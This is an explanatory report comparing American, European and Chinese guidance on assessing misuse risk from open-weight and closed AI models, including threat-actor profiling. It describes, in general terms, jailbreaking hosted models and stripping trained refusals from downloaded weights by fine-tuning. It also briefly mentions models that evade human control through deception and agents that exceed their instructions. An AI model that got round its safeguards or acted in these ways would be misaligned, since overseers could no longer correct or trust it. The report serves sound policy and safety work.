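# Assessing misuse risk from open-weight and closed frontier AI models: what standards bodies ask for

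## Models, access to their weights, and the bodies that write the guidance

Assessing misuse risk means judging how much an AI model could help people who want to do harm, and deciding how to respond before the model is released. The developers of large general-purpose models do most of this work themselves. Since 2024, government agencies and standards bodies in the United States, the European Union and China have published guidance on how to do it. All of the guidance is formally voluntary, though the European text is tied to a binding law. The risks considered include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and sexual abuse imagery.

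A developer's decision whether to release a model's weights shapes the whole assessment. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its partners, and other people use the model as a hosted service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can be used for many tasks. The EU law term for much the same thing is "general-purpose AI model". During training, the model learns its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

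Fine-tuning customises a finished model by training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training neglected. According to *Background*, the opening chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), customising a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and the gap will probably widen.

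Developers also fine-tune models to make them safer, for example by training them to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard, or measure against misuse, is built into the weights. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, staff who look for patterns of abuse, and limits on who may open an account. When a developer publishes the weights, the trained refusals are included but these other safeguards are not. The main American guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), warns that a model trained to refuse will often comply once an adversary rewords the request. A misuser who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning and share the altered model.

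### The range of access

Developers can provide access to a model in several ways that fall between keeping it in-house and letting anyone download it. They can offer it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, or stage a release, widening access over weeks or months so that problems show up while few people have the model. Licences can forbid certain uses of downloaded weights, but they are hard to enforce.

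Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most frontier models called "open source" are only open-weight, since their developers keep back the training data and pipeline. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because the weights are what a misuser needs.

The dividing line in this range is whether a model's weights are public. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, change it and switch it off. Once the weights are public, anyone can alter them, and there is no way to recall them. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Even if a distribution site deletes a model, people who already have a copy can pass it on. A host can also fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas corrected open weights reach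 only those who choose to install them, and someone misusing the model has no reason to do so.

Part of the appeal of an open-weight model is that a hospital or a bank can run it on its own machines without sending anyone its records. This also means the developer cannot see how the model is used.

The distinction between open-weight and closed models is less sharp in practice. People "jailbreak" hosted models by wording requests to get past the refusals, and some have weakened safeguards by fine-tuning through an API. The largest open-weight models, meanwhile, need data-centre hardware, which gives cloud companies and courts some control over their use. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think that the risk of malicious repurposing at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But one such actor can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else who has the hardware.

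A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. This is worse because researchers mostly study models that are already out, so, as NTIA observed, the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release. The host of a hosted model can still act on late evidence, but once weights are public, the evidence is useful for little beyond informing the next release and the defences of possible victims.

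Developers cannot recall weights once they are released, so more of the assessment has to happen before release. This does not settle whether a given model should stay closed, because open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims and let small firms build on work they could not afford to repeat.

### The American documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, with no power to regulate AI developers. Its guidance on misuse is NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's announcement of the second, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In American usage, a "dual-use foundation model"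 is one that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. For the second draft, the institute added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, and revised the text so that developers of open models could apply it proportionately. Comments on that draft closed on 15 March 2025.

NIST's AI 800-1 is probably best described as dormant. As far as the public record shows, NIST has never finalised it or announced a replacement or withdrawal. In early December 2026, the second draft was still the only item on AI 800-1 in NIST's list of the centre's news, though that list may have gaps, and a lack of news is weaker evidence than a notice would be. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in an outside tracker of technology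 rules, gives the draft's status as "processing consultation" from 15 March 2025 onwards. A list of current drafts that NIST dated 2 March 2026 also includes the second draft, but this proves little because the list still includes the superseded first draft.

The institute had based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act and two directives from President Biden, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and a national security memorandum of October 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft came out. That removed one instruction to write such guidelines but left the Act in place, so the revocation alone does not explain why the draft stalled.

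The institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump later signed an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports the order's effects on another agency. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

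The numbered series continued after the draft stalled, with AI 800-2 on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-3 on the statistics of evaluation and AI 800-4 on monitoring after deployment. Executive Gov reported that AI 800-2 was a draft open for comment until 31 March. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI released another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have a model's help. Judging by their subjects, these documents cover parts of AI 800-1, mostly measurement, but do not replace its account of the whole process from identifying a risk to managing a release.

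The centre's other recent guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. Its definition of an incident excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do, so it does not cover misuse.

AI 800-1 is a draft without legal force, and the institute that issued it no longer exists under the same name. The name change does not affect the technical advice, but nobody in government appears to be keeping it up to date.

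Executive Order 14110 asked NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, to analyze open weights and recommend policy. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather evidence, including on how long open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to act if the risk grew. The report is advisory, and revoking the order did not withdraw it, but its assessment of the evidence applies to the models of mid-2024.

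### Europe, China and the international standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that carry "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A provider may decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then show compliance by other means. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Providers of open-source models, whose weights are public, are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

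China's counterpart is the AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, the second a year later and version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework is guidance, but TC260's views carry more weight with companies than that suggests because it also writes technical standards that support China's binding rules on generative AI services. Tse and colleagues report that, for open models, TC260 recommends that developers work more closely with open-source communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security obligations.

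General standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) underlie all of these. ISO 31000 describes how any organisation can manage risk, and IEC 31010 collects techniques for assessing it. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts the ISO 31000 approach to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements against which an auditor can certify a company's AI management system. All four are in force, but following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. They cover far more than misuse, and they mainly offer a shared vocabulary rather than tests a developer could run on a model.

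Of the bodies discussed so far, only ISO, IEC and TC260 are standards bodies in the strict sense, meaning committees that agree on texts by a set procedure. NIST is a government agency that contributes to standards and writes its own guidance, NTIA is a policy office, and the Commission is a regulator. CAISI, like the UK AI Security Institute, both writes guidance and evaluates models. The two institutes have tested a closed model together before its deployment. According to NIST's list, CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after its June 2026 release, when the findings could no longer affect who had the weights.

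The framework by Tse and colleagues is an industry text. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the company that makes GLM-5.2. It is unusually specific about open weights. Z.AI publishes open weights as part of its business, which may influence how the framework weighs benefits against risks.

### The order of the work

In AI 800-1 the U.S. AI Safety Institute listed seven objectives: identify the potential misuse risk, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access where necessary, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose the developer's practices. Protection is on the list because a thief who copies a closed model's weights gets what a downloader of an open-weight model gets. There is no separate entry for the decision to release, although the other steps lead up to it. With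 that decision made explicit, and protection counted among the mitigations, the work runs as follows:

1. Identify who might misuse the model, for what, and how harm would follow.
2. Plan, which includes settling in advance how much risk is acceptable.
3. Measure what the model can do and how far it adds to what people could do already.
4. Mitigate the risk, and test whether the safeguards hold.
5. Decide whether to release the model, and in what form.
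6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose what the assessment found and how the developer reached its decision.

The institute described the process as iterative, so a developer that finds something unexpected during monitoring returns to the first step. With a hosted model, the developer can keep repeating the process for as long as the service runs. With an open-weight model, the developer loses most of its ability to carry out step six on the day of publication, and what remains of that step falls to other people. In its draft, the institute gives them roles: sites that host models can set terms of service and report evidence of misuse, companies that adapt a model can add their own safeguards, and users can report flaws to any of them.

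## How standards bodies define misuse risk

In the glossary of its second draft guidance on misuse risk, the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined the term as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". It took the meaning of "risk" from NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. The draft's introduction narrows the definition to harm to public safety or national security, a limit missing from the glossary.

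The European and Chinese texts define risk more broadly, with deliberate misuse as one of several causes of harm. The definition affects what a developer has to look for, and for some models it determines whether there is anything to assess.

### Intent, harm and probability

The word "deliberately" means that misuse depends on the user's purpose. If a pharmacist harms a patient because a model gave the wrong dose, that is an accident, but asking the same model for help poisoning a water supply is misuse, even if the answer is useless.

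The institute also distinguishes unauthorised access, such as stealing a model's weights, from unauthorised use, where someone with legitimate access uses the model for a forbidden purpose. Jailbreaking a hosted model is unauthorised use. When the developer publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them, so the assessment covers only use.

The draft uses "public safety" as shorthand for security, economic security, and public health or safety. The institute's examples of misuse are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber-attacks, and the generation of child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery of real people. It treats weapons as a potential future harm and the imagery as a current one. The list is not exhaustive. It omits fraud, for instance, although an appendix recommends working with others to protect against AI-enabled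 fraud. A developer has to decide for itself whether large-scale fraud threatens economic security enough to count.

The institute does not prescribe a formula for combining probability and magnitude. The simplest method is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people then comes to ten expected deaths a year, the same as misuse that is certain to kill ten people every year. Many people would not treat those two risks as equal, and the institute allows for this by accepting qualitative ratings as well as numbers. With either approach, an alarming capability that hardly anyone would use can carry less risk than a modest one that thousands of people abuse.

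The guidelines cover only "dual-use foundation models", which have dangerous capabilities, were trained on broad data, and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). This excludes a model with eight billion parameters, however capable it is, and a specialised model trained only on, say, protein sequences. The institute acknowledged in a note that people can also misuse many smaller, domain-specific models, but it left those models and accidents to other guidance.

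The definition covers a model with dangerous capabilities even if users receive it with safeguards against using those capabilities. This matters most for open-weight models, since someone who downloads the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

### Why the model alone does not settle the risk

The institute holds that misuse risk depends on the model as well as on the motives, resources and constraints of the people who might misuse it, the applications that other companies build around it, and society's defences. The main reason is that serious harm usually requires a series of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them.

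Suppose, for example, that an attack takes four independent steps and an attacker has an even chance of completing each one. The attack then succeeds about once in 16 attempts. A model that makes one step certain raises this to once in eight. Now suppose that controls on materials cut the chance of completing another step to one in a hundred. The attack succeeds once in 800 attempts without the model and once in 400 with it. The model doubles the attacker's chances in both cases, but it adds one success per 16 attempts in the first and one per 800 in the second. The number of attempts depends on how many people have the motive and the means, which testing the model cannot measure.

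For this reason, the institute asks developers to count existing barriers when they estimate risk. It also lists ways to strengthen them, such as working with scientists to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

The argument that barriers outside the model limit misuse is strong for biological weapons, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a means of distribution. It is much weaker for sexual abuse imagery, because the model's output is itself harmful and few barriers remain between the request and the harm. Cyber-attacks fall somewhere in between. A developer that relies on outside barriers therefore has to show that they exist for the misuse in question.

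Barriers also change, so the institute tells developers to update their estimates when the wider environment becomes more or less vulnerable. If a barrier weakens after release, the host of a closed model can tighten access in response to a new estimate, but the developer of an open-weight model no longer has that option.

### The seven challenges

The institute was frank about how immature the methods are. It listed seven challenges:

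1. **General purpose.** People can use foundation models in many fields and build them into many products, so a developer cannot foresee every misuse.
2. **Other causes of risk.** The model is only one element, and attackers may already have tools that serve them better.
3. **Prediction.** More data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but they are an imprecise guide to which dangerous tasks it will manage.
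4. **Imitating attackers.** Testers may lack an attacker's time, equipment or niche expertise, and a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical.
5. **Real conditions.** Good performance on one task may say little about another, even a similar-looking one.
6. **Scarce expertise.** Knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is closely guarded, and a developer may not have access to anyone who holds it.
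7. **Weak safeguards.** Protections are often brittle, and few techniques exist for judging whether they would be adequate in practice.

These problems can make an assessment overstate or understate risk. A simple benchmark can suggest a danger that disappears in a more realistic test, while a testing team with only a week may miss what a patient attacker would achieve in a year. A developer therefore has to work out which way each test is likely to err, because it cannot correct for all seven problems by assuming that its tests always exaggerate or always understate the risk.

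### What changed between the drafts, and who objected

The introduction to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, from July 2024, refers only to misuse "to cause harm", and the draft doesn't limit its scope to public safety until later sections. It also lists aiding "deception and obfuscation" as an example of misuse. The second draft states the public safety limit at the start and drops the deception example, though its definition of a dual-use foundation model still refers to models that evade human control through deception.

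The guidance on unacceptable risk changed more. In the first draft, the institute told each organisation to identify a level of misuse risk it would not accept and to set a threshold for every threat profile (a description of who might misuse the model, how, and with what result). In the second draft, it instead advised organisations to match expected capabilities to suitable safeguards, based on their own "risk tolerances". A developer can follow the second draft without setting a separate limit for each threat, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the developer kept to its limits.

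Other revisions made the definition more demanding to apply. The first draft mainly assessed the impact of successful misuse and treated the frequency of attempts as secondary. The second draft treats likelihood and impact as equally important, and limits the guidelines to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. The institute also added a section on eight groups besides the original developers, including cloud companies, hosting platforms and users, although its first draft had said that other parties were not the focus.

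The institute included its advice on open weights in the general practices rather than in a separate chapter. Developers of downloadable models should keep a channel for learning about misuse, work with hosting platforms to counter versions meant for harm, and plan for incidents where they cannot reduce access. The institute also changed the goal of preventing model theft to preventing unauthorised access "if necessary", which accommodates developers who intend to release their weights.

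Some of these changes match what commenters had asked for. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, made four requests about the first draft, according to ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024):

- **Context.** It wanted the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The second draft has no such division, but it does add the way companies integrate a model to the list of things that shape risk.
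- **Multi-agent systems.** The Center warned that misuse could cascade through networks of AI agents. None of the practices in the second draft deals with this.
- **Incident reporting.** It asked for a way to track misuse after deployment. The second draft includes practices for reporting misuse.
- **Open and closed models.** It asked for guidance suited to each. NIST named open models among the main updates in the second draft, without saying whose comments had prompted the change.

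The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations too.

Leaving out the multi-agent problem looks more serious now than in 2024, because developers routinely run many agents together. A definition built around one person misusing one model can still cover a criminal who directs a network of agents, but how to apply it is less clear when the harm comes from agents passing on instructions that no single user gave.

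The exclusion of accidents also drew comment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with loss of control over advanced AI, accepted the focus on misuse in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but said that accidents and misaligned models would need their own guidance. The second draft kept the exclusion and stated it explicitly. NIST's 2026 guidance on agents that exceed their instructions has since covered part of the gap.

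The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, commented on the second draft and was fairly content with its scope. It noted that the guidelines do not help developers prevent bias, unlawful discrimination or accidental harm, but agreed that one document could not cover everything. It worried that developers might read the exclusions as permission to neglect those risks. The institute had already tried to prevent this by telling developers to manage other risks with NIST's general framework.

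CDT's sharper criticism was about who assesses the risk. It wanted developers to consult independent experts, who have less stake in the outcome than employees do, and to include social scientists among them. This is hard to argue against, because in the institute's own account risk depends on people as well as models. Assessors therefore need to know how rogue actors behave or how intimate imagery typically spreads, and machine-learning engineers are unlikely to be the best source for that. NIST has not published a later draft, so it has not responded to the criticism.

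### The EU Code and systemic risk

The EU Code of Practice takes its central term, "systemic risk", from the AI Act. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, quotes part of the Act's definition, which covers harm to society as a whole "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain is the series of companies that build on a model and pass it on. The definition depends on how far a harm can spread, not on the intentions of the person who causes it.

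The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives signatories two tasks. The first is to compile a list of risks that could be systemic, drawing on past incidents, similar models and information from the EU's AI Office, and then analyse the nature and sources of each. The second is to address a fixed set of "specified" risks, whether or not they appear on that list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four specified risks as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

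The Code goes beyond misuse by including loss of control, which needs no malicious user, but it is narrower than NIST's draft in another respect. NIST's draft treats a single fake intimate image of a real person as a misuse harm. Under the Code, one such image is not systemic, and sexual imagery is not among the four specified risks. A signatory would have to identify sexual imagery as a risk through the open search, presumably by arguing that the model could produce such images in great numbers.

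Signatories make nearly the same calculation, estimating the probability and severity of harm for each risk. They can express the result as a rating such as "moderate", a matrix, or ranges of percentages and euros. They also gather information from outside the model, including market analyses and interviews with experts. The chapter applies to models and not to finished AI systems, but it says assessments should consider the software around a model and the computing power available to run it.

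The greater difference is that the institute's draft is about added risk, while the Code's rules for accepting risk rely mainly on tiers of capability, so a model can reach a tier even if a rival reached it first. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks where the data are too poor for a full assessment. Still, a signatory can do less for a model that is similarly safe to or safer than a suitable reference model, and it need not apply the Code's security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

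The Code has no separate section on open weights, but releasing them changes what a developer must do to comply. Safeguards must be robust enough for the planned release method, and Samwald and colleagues give fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand. One safeguard they suggest is withholding the weights at first. Developers must assess the same risks for downloadable and hosted models, but they have fewer ways to reduce those risks when the model is downloadable.

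### TC260's wider classification

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sorts AI risks into three classes in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026): risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and secondary risks that follow from its use. The framework has no separate class for misuse. Most misuse belongs under application, but a flaw that an attacker exploits could start as an inherent risk. In the preface, TC260 singles out automated, large-scale cyber-attacks, the spread of harm from networks into the physical world, and the possibility that self-improving AI will move beyond human control.

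The committee wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice carried by the Xinhua news agency (新华网). The new version puts more weight on grading risks and matching measures to the grade, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state media outlet 央广网. This resembles the European tiers more than the American comparison with existing tools.

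TC260 gives open models more explicit attention than either Western text. It first raised the subject in version 2.0 of its framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. One such risk is that defects in a base model spread to the products built on it and get worse there. This can happen without anyone intending harm, so much of it would fall outside NIST's definition of misuse.

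To address misuse, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to disclose risks, list prohibited uses, agree on shared rules, and tell people who download a model which security responsibilities come with it. Tse and colleagues attribute these requests to version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0. A state television interview about version 3.0, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), also describes prohibited uses for downloaded open models, so at least the request to list them appears to be current.

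A list of prohibited uses will not stop someone who has already decided to cause harm, but it can give a hosting platform grounds for removing an altered model, and law-abiding companies can use it to see what obligations they are accepting. These benefits depend on the terms staying with the model, and Tse and colleagues report that the modified versions people upload often lack the original use restrictions. Regulators can also put pressure on companies by using the framework as a benchmark for supervision, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in the interview carried by 华侨网.

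| Document | Risks covered | Does intent matter? | Absolute or comparative? | Separate treatment of open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, AI 800-1, second draft | CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks, sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate imagery, as examples | Yes; accidents are outside | Comparative: the risk a model adds | No; advice within the general practices |
| Samwald and colleagues, EU Code, safety chapter | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the provider finds | No | Mostly absolute, with some comparison to other models | No; the form of release affects safeguards and security duties |
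| TC260, framework 3.0 | Inherent, application and secondary risks | No | Mostly absolute, by grade | Yes; requests to providers and open-source communities |

### One model under three definitions

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a large general-purpose model that is good at virology. Vaccine researchers could use it to plan experiments and diagnose failed ones. Some of the same advice would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

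Under the American draft, the developer would ask who might deliberately misuse the model, how likely they are to succeed, how bad the result would be, and how much of this risk the model adds. If an equally capable model is already available for download, the new model may add very little, and the developer could reasonably report a low misuse risk. The developer would consider the value of the vaccine work when weighing the costs and benefits of its safeguards. It would not count an outbreak caused by a researcher following the model's bad advice, because that is an accident.

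The EU Code automatically includes biological weapons among the risks that a signatory must assess if its model carries systemic risk. Accidental outbreaks could also be included if the signatory judged that risk to be systemic. The availability of a comparable rival model would be evidence about the probability of harm, but it would not change the new model's capability tier. The Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more work. This is even harder with open weights. Developers can train a model to refuse a narrow set of requests, but someone who downloads the model may remove that training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, but it could make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

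Under TC260's approach, the developer would grade the risk and choose measures to match. Before anyone downloads the model, the developer and the open-source community would explain its dangers and list weapons work among the prohibited uses. They would also have to consider that an error in the model's knowledge of virology could spread to every AI laboratory assistant built on it.

If the developer instead trained a small model on viral proteins alone, the American draft would not cover it, because that draft covers only large models trained on broad data. The EU Code would not cover it either, because the model is not general-purpose. Of the three documents, only the Chinese framework, which deals with AI in general, would still apply, even if the small model were more useful to a weapons maker than the other model.

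## Describing who might misuse a model, and how

Because misuse is deliberate, a developer has to decide which people to worry about. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted developers to start before training, when there is no model to test. In its draft, the institute asks them to forecast what the model will be able to do, then write down who might exploit those abilities and how.

### Forecasting from proxy models

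The forecast relies on proxy models, which are deployed models with abilities similar to the planned one's. The developer finds out how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful or dual-use work in practice, and how well their safeguards hold. The institute preferred proxies that many people use and study, but it also suggested looking at weaker and stronger models. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one.

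The developer also has to estimate how wrong the forecast might be, given the differences between the models and the quality of the proxy's evaluations. Outside experts can help by experimenting with partly trained versions. If the model might need stronger safeguards, the institute advised testing it more often during training and planning for more mitigation.

A good proxy should resemble the new model in both ability and how it is released. A hosted model's misuse record partly reflects its owner's filters and account bans, so a developer that plans to publish weights cannot expect as clean a record. Another open-weight model is a closer match, but its developer cannot see what people do with it. Tse and colleagues suggest treating abuse of comparable hosted services as an indirect sign of how people misuse downloaded models. This evidence is probably a better guide to what people attempt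 than to how often they succeed.

The method is weakest for a model much more capable than any already deployed. Open-weight developers whose models trail the closed frontier have an advantage here, because they can learn from models the public has already used for months.

### The four parts of a threat profile

From the forecast, the developer draws up a list of threat profiles. For each one, the institute asks the developer to identify:

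1. the actor or actors who might misuse the model
2. the chain of tasks that leads to harm
3. how the model's capabilities bear on each task
4. the harm that could result.

The developer should base its profiles of potential misusers on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and record why it thinks the profiles cover enough. It then estimates the risk from each profile, taking into account how many such actors exist and how willing they are to misuse the model.

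One capability can appear in several profiles. The institute gave the example of automated searches for software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a state would use differently.

In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the institute said that detailed profiles are mainly necessary when a model may expand what malicious actors can do. Otherwise, a comparison with a proxy model is usually enough. The institute also expected government agencies to supply suitable profiles, since developers rarely have access to intelligence about terrorists.

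### Actors and barriers in chemical and biological misuse

The appendix separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, who usually lack some of these. The institute offered three illustrative non-state actors:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to relevant facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant field
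- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

These actors face different obstacles, which the institute sorted into three kinds. Technical barriers are gaps in scientific expertise, trouble diagnosing failed experiments, and a lack of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. Operational barriers include the need for facilities, materials, money, time and staff, as well as suppliers' checks on their customers. Motivational barriers concern whether someone thinks of using such a weapon, how difficult it seems, and whether they fear that investigators will identify them.

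The institute expected models to lower technical barriers more readily than operational ones. A model can explain a procedure but cannot provide a laboratory, although it may help someone work out the minimum facilities they need. The barriers that matter most depend on the actor. The person with a doctorate has already overcome much of the technical difficulty, while the lone novice would need help with nearly everything.

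Motivational barriers are easy to overlook because standard capability tests do not measure them. A model that makes a complex project seem manageable could keep someone from giving up. It could also reduce the need for collaborators, each of whom might have backed out or revealed the plan.

The appendix also suggests that developers consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. This seems to conflict with the main text, which excludes accidents.

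### Zhang's six attributes

Testers can't tell from a phrase like "limited expertise" whether an actor is a biology student or someone who has never entered a laboratory, or how long the actor will keep trying. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) tries to make these descriptions more precise by scoring each actor on six attributes. The taxonomy, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, has four tiers for infrastructure and five for each of the other attributes.

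| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using, running and altering AI models | Types prompts into existing services | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Size and structure of the group | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more |
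| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Time spent, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months |

The money tiers have a fairly solid basis. Zhang started from a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang treats the highest tier as provisional because few cases are that expensive.

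The time tiers rest on weaker evidence. Zhang combined the planning times of terrorist attacks with the number of days hackers spend inside a network before they are detected (a median of 14 in 2025). Zhang acknowledges that these figures cover different phases of an attack. The second figure also depends on the defenders, since a patient hacker whom a good security team catches on day two looks the same in the data as a hasty one.

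Two assessors might not give the same actor the same scores. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. That description fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the second, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang reviewed the taxonomy against a published checklist, but that does not replace having several people score the same cases.

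The taxonomy also leaves out motive, because Zhang set out to classify what actors can do. A completed profile can therefore help someone design a test, but it cannot show how likely an attack is. To estimate that, the developer still needs to answer the institute's questions about how many such people exist and what they want.

### How developers describe their adversaries

Zhang also reviewed the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by 21 April 2026, and extracted every description of who might misuse a model for CBRN weapons or cyber-attacks. The descriptions vary widely. Magic, which builds coding models, was among the most specific. It described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million of computing power. Amazon defined a moderately skilled attacker as someone with, for example, an undergraduate-level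 understanding of offensive cyber operations.

Other companies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. Anthropic described several kinds of actor for CBRN weapons but none for cyber-attacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor in either area.

Several companies that describe potential misusers vaguely also promise realistic tests. Microsoft, for example, says that testers should account for the resources available to the actors. But a test can only be realistic for a particular adversary, and outsiders cannot judge whether it is realistic if the company has not defined that adversary. Companies' conclusions about risk can also describe adversaries vaguely. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Naming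 the actor makes that finding much more useful than a general warning, though readers still have to guess what "moderately-resourced" means.

Secrecy can explain only part of the vagueness, since publishing a dollar range for "well-resourced" seems unlikely to help a terrorist. The institute thought developers might need to restrict detailed profiles to a small group, but it listed broad categories of actors, and the dimensions used to assess them, as useful to publish.

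Most of the detailed descriptions came from developers of closed models. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published any.

### Four tiers of actor under open release

Z.AI has since helped to fill this gap. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues sort actors mainly by what they can do to a model:

- **Ordinary users** run the model as they find it and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
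- **Skilled developers** can fine-tune and edit a model with public tools on a single machine.
- **Professional teams** have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning and for building agents around the model.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

With a hosted model, the developer can try to treat these groups differently, for example by limiting fine-tuning to verified customers. An open release reaches all of them at once. Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any single tier, because ordinary users can run a model whose safeguards a professional team has removed. A user who causes harm this way needs none of the team's skill and may be unknown to the team.

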